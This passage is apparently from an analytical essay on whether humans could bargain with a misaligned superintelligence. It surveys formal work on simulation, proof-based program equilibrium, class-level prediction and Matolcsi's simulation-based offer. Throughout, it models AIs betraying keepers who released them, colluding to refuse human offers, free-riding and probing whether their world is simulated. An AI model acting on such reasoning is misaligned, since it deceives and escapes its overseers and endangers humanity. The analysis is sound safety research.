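3. By the disposition, if "if x is provable, then x" is provable, then x is true.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if x is provable, then x is true.
5. The first four steps prove the statement in step 4, so that statement is provable.
6. By the disposition again, x is true.

Critch thinks moral philosophers have long done something roughly like this when they ask what everyone who thinks about how to behave could agree on. He expects the most widely shared norms to involve respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's fence or a national border. For example, he thinks aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. A superintelligence that kept this norm would leave humans alone, and nobody would have to follow its reasoning in detail.

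The proof uses the disposition twice, and every party has to have it, including the AI. A human who knows that the AI has it can complete the six steps without simulating anything, but someone who merely assumes it could write the same steps about an AI that will ignore the norm. Payor's lemma reduces what humans must know about the AI to a single fact about how it responds to proofs, but it can't help them find out whether that fact is true of the AI that will eventually decide. Critch strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey such norms, and he tells readers not to expect the norms to solve AI safety.

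One critic doubted that useful shortcuts exist in general, and suspected that trading with arbitrary partners requires a full and perfectly accurate simulation. This is too strong if it means that only simulation can create dependence, because the ordinary players in the first version of the toy game can work out the clever players' policy with a few sums. It is more convincing about arbitrary partners, whose decisions may not rest on any argument short enough for someone else to reproduce. A defender of shortcuts conceded that some of the better reasons for expecting them come from the physics of our universe and might not apply elsewhere, which matters more for trade with distant universes than for a human and an AI in the same building.

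Another commenter questioned whether arguments can replace simulation. With arguments alone, an agent can cooperate only with those it can already prove will cooperate if it does. People added simulation to these stories to create a link with agents who would otherwise have none. The commenter also admitted that it would be hard to simulate an agent you could prove nothing about. A human who can't prove anything useful about a superintelligence therefore probably can't use either method.

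The critic who insisted on simulation also thought that people respect boundaries mainly because the person on the other side can retaliate, which humans couldn't do against AIs able to replace them at every job. A third commenter similarly worried that while someone powerless will gladly accept a norm rather than be crushed, an all-powerful agent that knows nobody can match it probably has no interest in one. A superintelligence unsure of its rank might keep certain norms in case it meets something stronger. Those norms would probably reflect what powerful agents want from one another, and could protect the boundaries of superintelligences but not those of humans.

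## Formal models of weaker reasoners facing stronger ones

Whether a short argument can replace a simulation is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have answered it exactly for some very simple agents. In most of their models, one party has more computing power than the other and can work out everything the weaker one will do.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example close to the bargain. An AI plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, the AI averages 1.8 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting. The example assumes the programmers' accuracy, and in 2022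 Soares argued that humans wouldn't have it.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a variant of Newcomb's problem known as Agent Simulates Predictor, which *Example decision theory problem* later made public:

1. The predictor can't run the agent. She knows only which decision theory it follows and how much computing power it has.
2. The agent follows UDT and can run the predictor in full. It does so and learns what she put in the opaque box.
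3. The agent now treats the contents as a fixed fact that doesn't vary with its choice. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so it takes both.
4. The predictor can work out steps 2 and 3 from the little she knows. She leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

An agent too weak to simulate the predictor would have taken one box and left with $1,000,000. Drescher credited Dai and others with earlier versions based on the prisoner's dilemma. In one of these, the players move in turn, and the second player can calculate the first player's move. The second player then learns nothing new about that move from its own choice, so it defects. The first player expects this and defects too.

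In the release form of the bargain, humans are the predictor. They can follow the four steps without simulating anything, and they would correctly conclude that an AI of this kind will betray them. So weak reasoners can sometimes predict a superintelligence reliably, but here they can respond to the predicted betrayal only by keeping the AI confined.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes the problem by modeling both parties as programs that search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA never proves anything false. One search is unlimited, and the other covers only proofs up to a fixed length.

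| Predictor | Agent | Agent's choice | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited search in PA | limited search in ZFC | one box | full |
| limited search in ZFC | unlimited search in PA | both boxes | empty |

In the first row, the agent can prove that the predictor will be right about it. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, the agent does take one box, because PA is sound. Conversely, if the agent takes one box, PA can prove it, because the agent's run is finite and a proof can follow it step by step. The box is therefore full exactly when the agent takes one box, and the agent chooses on that basis.

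In the second row, the agent has enough computing power to follow the predictor's search to its end and see the prediction. But PA can't prove that ZFC is sound, so the agent has no proof that the prediction is correct. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it finds a proof that taking both brings $1,000. It takes both in either case, and the predictor can prove that it will.

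The extra computing power hurts the agent only because the agent has no grounds for trusting the predictor. One commenter thought that an agent in this position might be right to take both boxes. Another called the predictor's advantage unfair. If each side assumed as an axiom that the other's axioms were consistent, both sets of axioms would be inconsistent. Without such an axiom, the predictor couldn't prove what the agent would do.

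Like the predictor in the second row, a human facing a superintelligence has less computing power. But the human lacks her advantage in axioms, because the AI can presumably use any axioms that humans can. The AI also doesn't need an axiom to decide whether to trust the human's judgement, because it can simulate the human and check whether they would have made the same prediction about a traitor.

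The weaker reasoner can do better than the stronger one. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can perfectly simulate the human, who knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, and the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein find this uncomfortable because more predictive power shouldn't harm an agent.

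The human gets $9 from a far stronger player without simulating it, because the agent's best reply to a 9 is to write 1. The hoped-for bargain looks similar, but the agent's best reply to a human who has already released it is to keep everything. A player whose move the other can foresee does well only if the other's best reply happens to suit them, and in rock-paper-scissors such a player loses every time.

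### Choosing a policy before computing the prediction

The usual fix is for the agent to choose a policy, a rule for what to do given each thing it might learn, before it works out what the predictor did. In Drescher's problem, it would compare always taking one box, whatever the simulation shows, with always taking both. The predictor understands the agent well enough to foresee either policy, so the first earns $1,000,000 and the second $1,000. The agent adopts the first and keeps to it even after computing that the box is full.

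Soares and Fallenstein explain the advantage with a case of blackmail. A researcher can predict an AI's behavior and has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The AI can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher will deploy it only if confident that the AI will pay. An AI that waits until the virus is out and then picks the cheaper option will pay, so the researcher deploys it. If the AI instead has a policy of refusing, the researcher never deploys the virus.

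An updateless agent already handles observations in this way. Drescher's problem is harder because the agent calculates the prediction instead of observing it, so it has to choose its policy before finishing its calculations. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes that the agent think for a short time, use its rough early beliefs to pick a policy, and then follow that policy in how it uses everything it works out later.

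The drawback is that the agent must make its most important choice when it knows least. If it chooses too early, its beliefs are still chaotic and the policy may be bad. If it waits too long, it may already have calculated the prediction it was supposed to ignore. Demski left open whether there is a principled way to pick the moment. The agent also can no longer make the best reply to what others do. In the number game, an agent with a policy of always writing 5 gets nothing if the human has settled on 9, though a human who knew about the policy would write 5.

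Yudkowsky suggested in 2009 that extra computing power can't really hurt, because an agent can always use less of it. Dai replied that the other players might then decide to use less as well, or might distrust an agent they couldn't simulate.

Policy selection adds a condition that the AI must meet for the bargain to work, and the humans must still meet all of theirs. An AI that fixes its policy early will choose to keep the bargain only if it believes at that point that humans will respond to its policy. If it can already see that they will release it on a guess, its best policy is to betray them. It may well see this, since an AI trained on human writing presumably learns how people make decisions long before it settles on a decision theory.

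### Programs that read each other's code

Program equilibrium is a model in which two people each submit a program to play a game, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. The programs are in equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different one. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

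The simplest solution, which several researchers discovered independently from the 1980s on, is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies get 3 each. Anyone who submits something else faces defection and gets at most 1. But one extra space in either copy's code makes both defect, so a human and a superintelligence could never pass the test. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that AIs built for different purposes would also necessarily have different code.

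In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, LaVictoire, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced this check with a search for a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that two FairBots don't get stuck in an endless loop, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The theorem is that if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

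*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the derivation. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy:

1. FairBot cooperates with its copy if it finds a proof of P. So if P is provable, P is true.
2. Step 1 follows directly from FairBot's code, so FairBot's own axioms can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, those axioms can also prove P.
4. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

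Neither copy runs the other. This shortcut fails for most statements, because a system of axioms can't generally prove that whatever it proves is true. It works here because FairBot's code turns a proof of cooperation into actual cooperation. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the same four steps would lead a program to defect against its copy if it looked for a proof of defection and defected on finding one.

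FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, as long as FairBot's axioms are sound, because there is no proof that such an opponent cooperates. Anyone who submits a program that defects against FairBot therefore gets 1 instead of 3.

### Provers of unequal strength

FairBot's argument doesn't require equally strong opponents. Suppose one FairBot uses weak axioms and another uses stronger axioms that can prove everything the weak ones can. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If the weak axioms prove P, the strong axioms do too. Each program then has a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. P is therefore true if the weak axioms prove it. The weak axioms can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they prove P, and both programs cooperate.

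A weaker reasoner can thus make its choice depend on a stronger one's without simulating it. This is the clearest formal counterexample to the idea that simulation is necessary, and Yudkowsky's 2009 claim to Dai that weak players could predict strong ones depended on such a result.

The original FairBot can search forever, which no real program can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length. Two such programs still cooperate if both limits are long enough, even if one program can search longer proofs than the other. Critch assumed that checking a proof inside the system requires a further proof of roughly proportional length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the result still holds if the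 length of the further proof grows no faster than some fixed power of the original proof's length.

Differences in axioms cause more trouble once programs try to exploit each other. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 4. PrudentBot is more ruthless and defects against any program that would cooperate with one that always defects. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot therefore has to prove that FairBot would not cooperate with a program that always defects. FairBot would cooperate with such a program only if FairBot's axioms proved something false, and no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore needs an extra axiom saying that FairBot's axioms are consistent. Filan points out that making a program's axioms too strong can also backfire, because others may then find it hard to prove anything about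 it.

One of the three conditions for a human to use these results is having the code that will actually make the decision. Even if the current AI hasn't disguised its code, the human doesn't have its successor's code.

The proof also has to be short enough to find or check. The theorem guarantees this for FairBot because FairBot's rule for cooperating is a few readable lines. A modern AI has no such lines, and Oesterheld wonders what real programs anyone could prove useful things about. He and Filan both treat the proofs as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs that two parties might have about each other. Filan hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs but doesn't know whether it does. If it doesn't, these results don't help a human who has good reasons to be 95% sure of the AI.

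Finally, the AI has to be running a program like FairBot. In the model, people choose which programs to submit, and the programs follow their code. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the model leaves out how an agent should learn or reason its way to such a rule. In the bargain, humans are supposed to be dealing with an AI that chose its own rule, and it would prefer PrudentBot's rule or a more ruthless one.

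### Simulating with a small chance of stopping

The most obvious program for this game simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, neither finishes, because each keeps simulating the other. Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019 as εGroundedFairBot, takes three lines of code. With a small probability ε, such as 1%, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies its move.

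When two copies meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of stopping, so on average the chain is about 99 simulations deep. It always ends in a program that cooperated without looking, and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability q, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs, the opponent then averages

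1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

At ε = 1%, the opponent's expected payoff is 1.03 if it always defects and 3 if it always cooperates. Cooperating is its best reply as long as ε is below two thirds.

This program has to run its opponent 99% of the time, so a human can't use it against a superintelligence, but the superintelligence could use it against the human. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) covers a pair of this kind, in which one program simulates and the other looks for proofs. In the simplest version, the prover cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will". The proof is easy against the three-line program, because that program either cooperates without running the prover or copies the prover's move. So the prover cooperates, and the simulator does too.

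Oesterheld's model is probably the closest formal match to what the bargain requires, because the strong party simulates the weak one and the weak party only has to understand a short rule. It also shows that simulation alone doesn't cause the trouble in Drescher's problem. Both Drescher's agent and Oesterheld's program compute the other party's move. Drescher's agent then makes its best reply, while Oesterheld's program copies the move, even though defecting against a cooperator would bring it 4 instead of 3. Copying is still worthwhile because the other side reads the rule before deciding. A human who can't confirm that the AI will copy rather than exploit is in the same position as someone facing Drescher's agent.

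If there are several AIs, or several groups of humans, the programs need more coordination. A program that simulates two opponents, each of which simulates two more, produces a tree of simulations that keeps growing unless each simulation has at least a one-half chance of stopping. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers, so that all the simulations stop at the same point. Without a shared list, two players who each simulate a third may disagree about whether she defects, and she can exploit this by defecting rarely enough that they seldom both catch her.

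Like the general argument that smart agents cooperate, these models don't determine how much each side gets. Programs that check for identical code can sustain any outcome that each player prefers to being punished as hard as possible by all the others. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about this result because it permits many terrible outcomes as well as good ones. If a superintelligence could punish humans severely, almost any agreement would leave them better off than the punishment would, even one that gave them next to nothing.

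### Programs that pay rocks

FairBot and εGroundedFairBot both cooperate with anything that cooperates unconditionally. This would suit humans very well, because an AI that followed either rule would reward a keeper who had released it on a guess. Soares's AI doesn't reward such a keeper, and a paperclipper that could choose its rule would want one that doesn't.

Filan would like a program that checks whether its opponent would cooperate even if the program defected, and defects if so. This is almost exactly what Soares expects a released AI to check about its keeper. A proof-based program could first search for a proof that the opponent would cooperate anyway. It would then defect against the cooperate-rock, and two copies would seem to remain safe from each other because they always make the same move. Oesterheld found the idea more principled than PrudentBot's check but warned that a program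 often can't prove that another program's search for a proof will fail, which might prevent the two copies from cooperating. The check is even harder for a program that uses simulation, because it isn't clear what it means to run an opponent against a version of oneself that defects.

Oesterheld also offers a reason to cooperate with programs that always cooperate. Suppose that somebody picks the opponent at random from a series of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with those who cooperate with the first, the third only with those who cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets the first might be inside a simulation run by the second, which would respond to defection by defecting. Oesterheld thinks this argument makes sense if whoever wrote the opponent knows this research, but he guesses that about 30% of the entries in an ordinary tournament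 don't work, and a program does better by exploiting those.

A superintelligence would have to decide whether its keeper was more like the expert or the broken entry. Nothing in Soares's story suggests that anyone is testing how the AI treats keepers who guess. If the AI thought someone might be testing this, it would have a reason to pay that doesn't depend on the keeper predicting anything.

### A single number for similarity

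In practice, people rarely see all of an opponent's code and may not want to reveal their own. Oesterheld thinks partial information is a natural direction for future work. His example is two people who delegate to language models, where each can read the other's prompt but can't do much with the model's weights.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), which Oesterheld co-wrote, reduces the information about the other program to a single number that measures how similar the two programs are. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the number shows a close match and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate, while a player who submits a different program risks a poor match, which would make the other program defect. Oesterheld told AXRP that under some conditions only good equilibria remain, which is an improvement on full transparency, where nearly any outcome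 is possible.

A toy calculation shows how reliable the number has to be. Suppose that two copies register as a match with probability a, that a program which always defects registers as a match with probability b, and that both players see the same result. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs, a copy averages 1 + 2a and the defector averages 1 + 3b. Copies do better only if

b/a < 2/3

If copies match 90% of the time, defectors must match less than 60% of the time. As in the release form, the result depends on the ratio of how often the other side trusts a cooperator to how often it trusts a defector.

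The number helps only if it measures the right kind of similarity. A superintelligence that learned from human writing might resemble a human in vocabulary, factual beliefs and even views on decision theory, and still plan to betray its keeper. Two AIs might differ in a single line that determines what they do after release, yet be nearly identical by most measures, so that b is almost equal to a. Somebody would also have to produce the number, and humans would have trouble checking it.

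### Paying for a simulation

Game theorists have also studied games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. In a toy version that fits the release form, the AI decides whether to hand over half the universe. The human can refuse to release it, release it blindly, or simulate it and release it only if the simulated AI does so. The human gains 1 if the released AI hands over half the universe, loses 4 if it betrays them, and gets 0 by refusing. Simulating the AI lowers the human's payoff by 0.2 and always predicts the AI's decision correctly.

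If the human always ran the simulation, the AI would always pay. But then the human could save the 0.2 by releasing the AI blindly, which would let the AI safely betray them. So in equilibrium both sides randomize. The human runs the simulation half the time and otherwise releases the AI blindly, and the AI pays 95% of the time.

Neither side can do better by switching. The AI expects half the universe either way, because it always gets out if it gives up half, and gets out half the time but keeps everything if it betrays the human. The human expects 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 with the simulation and 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 without it.

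In this game, the AI betrays the human with probability c/4, where c is the payoff the human gives up to simulate the AI, so the AI betrays less often when c is smaller. When c is above 0.8, simulating is no longer worthwhile, and the human refuses to release anything.

To get a share s of the universe, the human has to run the simulation with probability at least s. This follows from the earlier limit of 1 − r0/r1, because an AI that would hand over the share always gets out, while one that wouldn't gets out only when the human doesn't run the simulation. For a millionth of the universe, a one-in-a-million chance of running the simulation would be enough.

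This works only if the AI has to decide without knowing whether anyone ran the simulation. As with readers and guessers, an AI that knew would reward only the humans who had run it.

The model also assumes that humans could run a faithful simulation with enough resources. Such a simulation would itself be a superintelligence running on their hardware, and they would have to keep it from escaping while they waited for its answer.

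## Predicting a class of AIs instead of one AI

Humans don't have to run a superintelligence to know who built it, how they trained it, or that it reasons by LDT. They might know nothing else about it, much as a car insurer may know only a driver's age and postcode. The insurer can still predict quite accurately how many of its customers will crash. But if it charges everyone of the same age and postcode the same premium, a driver can't lower their premium by driving carefully.

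### Holding one AI's code fixed

Soares doesn't think it is enough for humans to approve good AIs more often than bad ones. His test concerns a single misaligned AI, number 6,098,723,094, and comes down to three steps:

1. Take the code of this AI and leave every line of it alone.
2. Suppose that the code leads the AI to pay, and then suppose that it leads the AI to betray the humans.
3. Ask whether the humans would have released it either way.

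Facts about the class, such as who trained the AI and how others of its kind behave, are the same whether this AI would cooperate or betray the humans. Humans who relied on those facts would release it either way, as in the example of the two training methods. Even if they are right that 999 in every 1,000 AIs of this kind would cooperate, the remaining one would lose nothing by betraying them.

The other 999 AIs in the class could reason the same way, so it is hard to see why they would pay. Unless their values would make them pay anyway, humans who release every member of the class remove their reason to pay, and the belief that they will pay becomes false.

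### Choosing for part of the class

The best reply is to accept Soares's test and apply it to AIs that reason alike. If a thousand AIs contain the same decision procedure, it can't return "pay" in one of them and "betray" in the others when they face the same problem. So when one of them asks what would have happened if it had decided to pay, it must imagine the others paying too. In that case, humans who could never have detected a change in one AI might have formed a different opinion of the whole class.

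LDT treats elections this way. Yudkowsky, in *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, imagines a contest that one candidate loses by 50,220 votes to 50,833. One more vote for the loser would not have changed the result, so CDT implies voting wasn't worth the two hours it would have taken. Under LDT, a voter weighs the total time spent by everyone who decides for similar reasons against the combined effect of their votes. If 614 of the losing candidate's supporters all stayed home for the same reason, they could have changed the result by voting.

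A toy calculation, which is an illustration and not part of anybody's published argument, shows what this could earn humans. Suppose they release an AI with probability

a + b × f

where f is the fraction of its class that would pay. Here a is their willingness to release an AI when no member of the class would pay, and b is how much more willing they would be if every member would. One AI's choice carries a fraction c of the class with it, counting itself. The payment is a share s of the universe. The AI values every part of the universe equally and gets nothing if it stays confined.

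Start with a class in which nobody pays. An AI that betrays the humans gets out with probability a and keeps everything, which is worth a. If it pays, a fraction c of the class pays too, so it gets out with probability a + bc and keeps 1 − s of the universe. That is worth (a + bc)(1 − s). Paying is better only if

b × c × (1 − s) > s × a

In the table, a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, so humans release an AI 50% of the time if its whole class would betray them and 90% of the time if the whole class would pay.

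| Payment | Share (s) | Fraction of the class that one AI must carry (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the universe | 0.5 | more than 1.25, which is impossible |
| A tenth | 0.1 | more than 14% |
| A hundredth | 0.01 | more than 1.3% |
| One part in a million | 10^-6 | more than 1.25 in a million |
| One part in a trillion | 10^-12 | more than 1.25 in a trillion |

Half the universe is out of reach even if every AI in the class makes the same choice, because r0 is then 0.5 and r1 is 0.9, which puts the earlier limit of 1 − r0/r1 at about 44%. A millionth looks easy by comparison, since in a class of a million AIs it would be enough for one AI's choice to lead one other AI to choose the same way.

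### Whether humans would respond to the class

The calculation assumes that b is 0.4. An election result depends on how people vote because officials count the votes, but nobody can count how many superintelligences would pay, since none has yet had the choice. Humans have only an opinion about f, and b is above zero only if that opinion depends on what the AIs will decide. Someone who reads about decision theory and concludes that LDT agents usually cooperate would have read the same things whatever the AIs were going to do. For that person, b is zero and the AIs have no reason to pay, even if they all choose together.

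The difference between r1 and r0 is b × c, so a small c reduces the effect of humans' sensitivity to the class as a whole. If one AI accounts for a thousandth of its class, humans gain by thinking about the class only if they respond to its behaviour over a thousand times more strongly than they would to a single AI's.

Humans might make their choices depend on a superintelligence's decision by watching weaker AIs from the same class, which could build up a record of keeping small bargains. If the superintelligence decided by the procedure that had produced the record, then its betraying humans would imply that the record had been bad, and humans would probably have kept the superintelligence confined. But the weaker AIs were in a different situation. Hofstadter's principle was that ideal thinkers who face the same situation will reach the same answer if they rely on reasoning alone. *Superrational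 types* (2018) takes "the same situation" to require that everyone has the same possible actions, with the same consequences for everyone. An AI that humans can still switch off has much more to lose by cheating them than a superintelligence does. A procedure of keeping bargains only while somebody can punish cheating would produce both the good record and the later betrayal.

Humans or their successors could also sample AIs from the class and simulate them, if they had enough computing power.

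### Which AIs choose together

It is also unclear how large c would be. Hofstadter ran his game with twenty friends in 1983, using different payoffs from the version Oesterheld analyses. A cooperator got $3 for each other cooperator. A defector got $5 for each cooperator and $1 for each other defector. Each player would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. In the end, 14 defected and 6 cooperated.

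The early replies predicted the later ones well. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* estimates from this that each of the first seven players could regard about two of the remaining 13 as making the same choice as them. That isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If nobody else cooperates, a player needs at least seven others to make the same choice, because eight cooperators get $21 each and seven get only $18.

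Even two may be too many. If each player had independently had a 70% chance of defecting, the first seven replies would have been just as good a guide to the rest, but no one else would have chosen differently if one player had. Steady proportions show that people resemble one another, but they don't measure c, the part of the class that would have chosen differently if this member had.

AIs could be far more alike than Hofstadter's friends, since a company can run many copies of one model. AIs that share only a decision theory would be much less alike. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that two agents can use the same theory and still model a problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, and take different shortcuts when the ideal answer is too hard to calculate. AIs that developers selected for success against different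 opponents might also have learned to bargain differently. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) is stricter, holding that Hofstadter's argument fails unless the agents are identical and know it.

Yudkowsky leaves open which people count as deciding together, even for human voters. A voter's group might be larger when deciding whether to vote than when deciding whom to vote for. People who vote because of LDT might be so few that they shouldn't bother until more people have heard of it. Or LDT might only remove an objection to voting for ordinary reasons, in which case people who vote because of it belong in the same group as ordinary voters. Similarly, a great many AIs might decide together whether to take bargains with weaker minds seriously, while very few decide together whether to give a millionth of the universe to a keeper who understood half of their code.

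The class humans have in mind may also differ from the group of AIs that choose together. Humans sort AIs by visible features, such as the developer or the training method, while the AI cares about which others would decide as it does, whoever built them. Suppose humans treat 10,000 equally likely designs as one class, and only 20 of these would decide together with a particular AI, counting itself. Then c is 0.2%, and with the same a and b, humans could ask that AI for at most about 0.16% of the universe. They could raise c by defining the class more narrowly, but this brings them closer to having to predict a single AI.

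### Members that can tell themselves apart

An AI might also benefit from the trust that others in its class have earned while giving up nothing itself. Suppose the class consists of ten equal groups, and each AI can tell which group it belongs to from a detail of its code that humans can't see. The share to be given up is a tenth of the universe, and a and b are still 0.5 and 0.4. The last two columns show the share of the universe that an AI can expect.

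| What the groups do | Chance of release | An AI that pays | An AI that betrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pay | 90% | 81% | |
| Nine pay and one betrays | 86% | 77.4% | 86% |
| One pays and nine betray | 54% | 48.6% | 54% |
| All ten betray | 50% | | 50% |

Each group does better by betraying the humans, whatever the other nine do. If all ten betray them, each AI can expect 50% of the universe instead of 81%, so the groups are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another.

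LDT agents might avoid this problem. If an AI's only reason to betray is that a detail in its code distinguishes its group from the others, the other nine groups can find the same reason. An LDT agent that understood this would see that it was choosing for all ten groups and would ignore the detail. It gains by using the detail only if it has a reason that the other groups lack, like the AI in Dai's story whose builder secretly made it a defector.

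A capable AI might look for such a reason. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that an agent that can make its bargaining decisions independent of its counterpart's has an incentive to do so if it is confident enough that the counterpart will give way. In the class of ten groups, the counterparts are the other AIs, and the free rider counts on them to keep paying. An AI that follows EDT may not need a special reason if it already knows what the rest of the class does. Yudkowsky similarly expects EDT voters to see less point in voting because they have already seen how people like them voted in earlier elections.

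*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) examines when groups would break away from a compromise between agents who have different values and reason similarly but live too far apart to affect one another. A standard compromise, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of everyone's gains. Treutlein shows that members of a subgroup can sometimes do better by abandoning it and cooperating only with one another.

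Whether any compromise is safe from agents leaving it depends on how the others respond. Treutlein assumes that each agent's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all the agents. A stable compromise then always exists if those who leave must expect the remaining agents to keep cooperating efficiently with each other and, within that limit, to respond in the way that is worst for those who left. If each remaining agent instead pursues only its own interests, there may be no stable compromise. The AIs in the ten groups couldn't do much to deter a group from leaving, because humans can't tell that group from the others and so can't be made to refuse it in particular.

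### Possible AIs against the humans

AIs that can choose together might also choose to resist the humans. One commenter on Soares's 2022 post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, describes how all the AIs that humans might create could agree to accept no less than half the universe. They would agree before any of them knows whether it will exist, and whichever one gets out would divide its half among all their goals, in proportion to how likely humans were to create each AI.

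The division makes it easier for an AI to refuse. Suppose humans offer a particular AI a single star and will shut it down if it refuses. They had one chance in a million of creating it, and the reachable universe contains 10^24 star systems. If the AI refuses and the humans later give in to another AI, that AI devotes a millionth of its half to the first AI's goal, which comes to 5 × 10^17 stars. The first AI therefore does better by refusing, unless the humans are almost certain never to give in.

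This understanding needs the same kind of dependence as the bargain with humans. Each AI's refusal has to depend on the others', and the one that gets out has to share its half with AIs that can no longer do anything for it. The AIs would also have to agree on the division. *Anthropic decision theory* notes that agents who aren't alike may disagree about who should get most of the gains, and so have to negotiate. If possible AIs are too varied to unite against humans, they are probably also too varied for the decisions of much of the class to depend on whether one AI keeps its bargain with humans. But superintelligences should at least be able to predict one another far better than humans can predict any of them.

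Another commenter thought that AIs with different goals might initially compete. Humans who could create a paperclip maximiser, then a diamond maximiser, then one that wants smiley faces could let them bid against each other. But the commenter suspected that superintelligences would all calculate the same limit on what to offer humans and refuse to exceed it. An AI that learned a rival company was about to release its own AI might commit to giving humans at most 0.00001% of the universe, which the humans would grudgingly accept.

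The ultimatum game shows how LDT can support such hard bargaining. In Arbital's version, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. If the proposer follows CDT and knows that the responder follows LDT, the responder can refuse anything less than $9. The proposer will offer $9, because keeping $1 is better than getting nothing. Humans who would take any deal that beats their chances with the next AI are in much the same position as this proposer.

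Two LDT agents might treat each other more gently. Yudkowsky has suggested that a responder should accept any offer it considers fair and refuse worse ones just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. A responder who considers $5 fair would accept $4 about 83% of the time, so a proposer who tried to keep $6 would average $4.98. By the same rule, an AI that considered half the universe fair would accept 0.1% of it about half the time. Humans who made that offer would average slightly less than half the universe, no better than if they had offered half. They could expect this average only if they could read the AI well enough to bargain with it.

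AIs that all want the same thing need an agreement less. The commenter who imagined the joint refusal also pointed out that if an AI's values are common among the AIs people are likely to build, it gains little by getting out itself, because it can leave the universe to the next lab's AI that shares them. It cares about the chance that humans will ever release any AI with those values.

In the toy calculation, suppose that every AI in the class wants paperclips and that they all choose together, so c is 1. Humans create up to ten of them in turn, deciding independently whether to release each, and stop once they release one. If the class would betray humans, they release each AI with probability 0.5, so the chance that they release one is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%. If the class would give humans the share they ask for, they are practically certain to release one, so the most they could ask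 for falls from 44% of the universe to about 0.1%.

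## Simulating a weaker AI in place of the superintelligence

Humans would need far more computing power than any keeper has to sample AIs from a class and run them. A civilisation that had solved alignment and spread through space would have that power, and a superintelligence to help use it. The civilisation would still struggle to simulate a rival as large as its own superintelligence, but it could more easily simulate a young AI that is just capable enough to take over the world and has not yet built far smarter successors.

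David Matolcsi bases a version of the rescue form on this idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. This version doesn't require anyone alive today to predict an AI.

### The offer

Suppose that humanity solves alignment and goes on to control a large part of the universe. Matolcsi wants it to use a small fraction of its resources as follows:

1. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. They are convincing enough that a young AI inside one can't tell it from reality.
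2. In each simulation, a misaligned AI takes over while the simulators watch.
3. The AI passes if it stops anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves the humans unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them. Humans must be free to live on Earth for at least a billion years, with only as much interference as it takes to stop them from wiping themselves out.
4. The AI has to do this before it makes itself much smarter and before it starts testing whether its world is real.
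5. The simulators' own superintelligence checks that the commitment binds the AI and all its successors. If it does, they reveal themselves and give the AI 10 real planets, to use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone.
6. An AI that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

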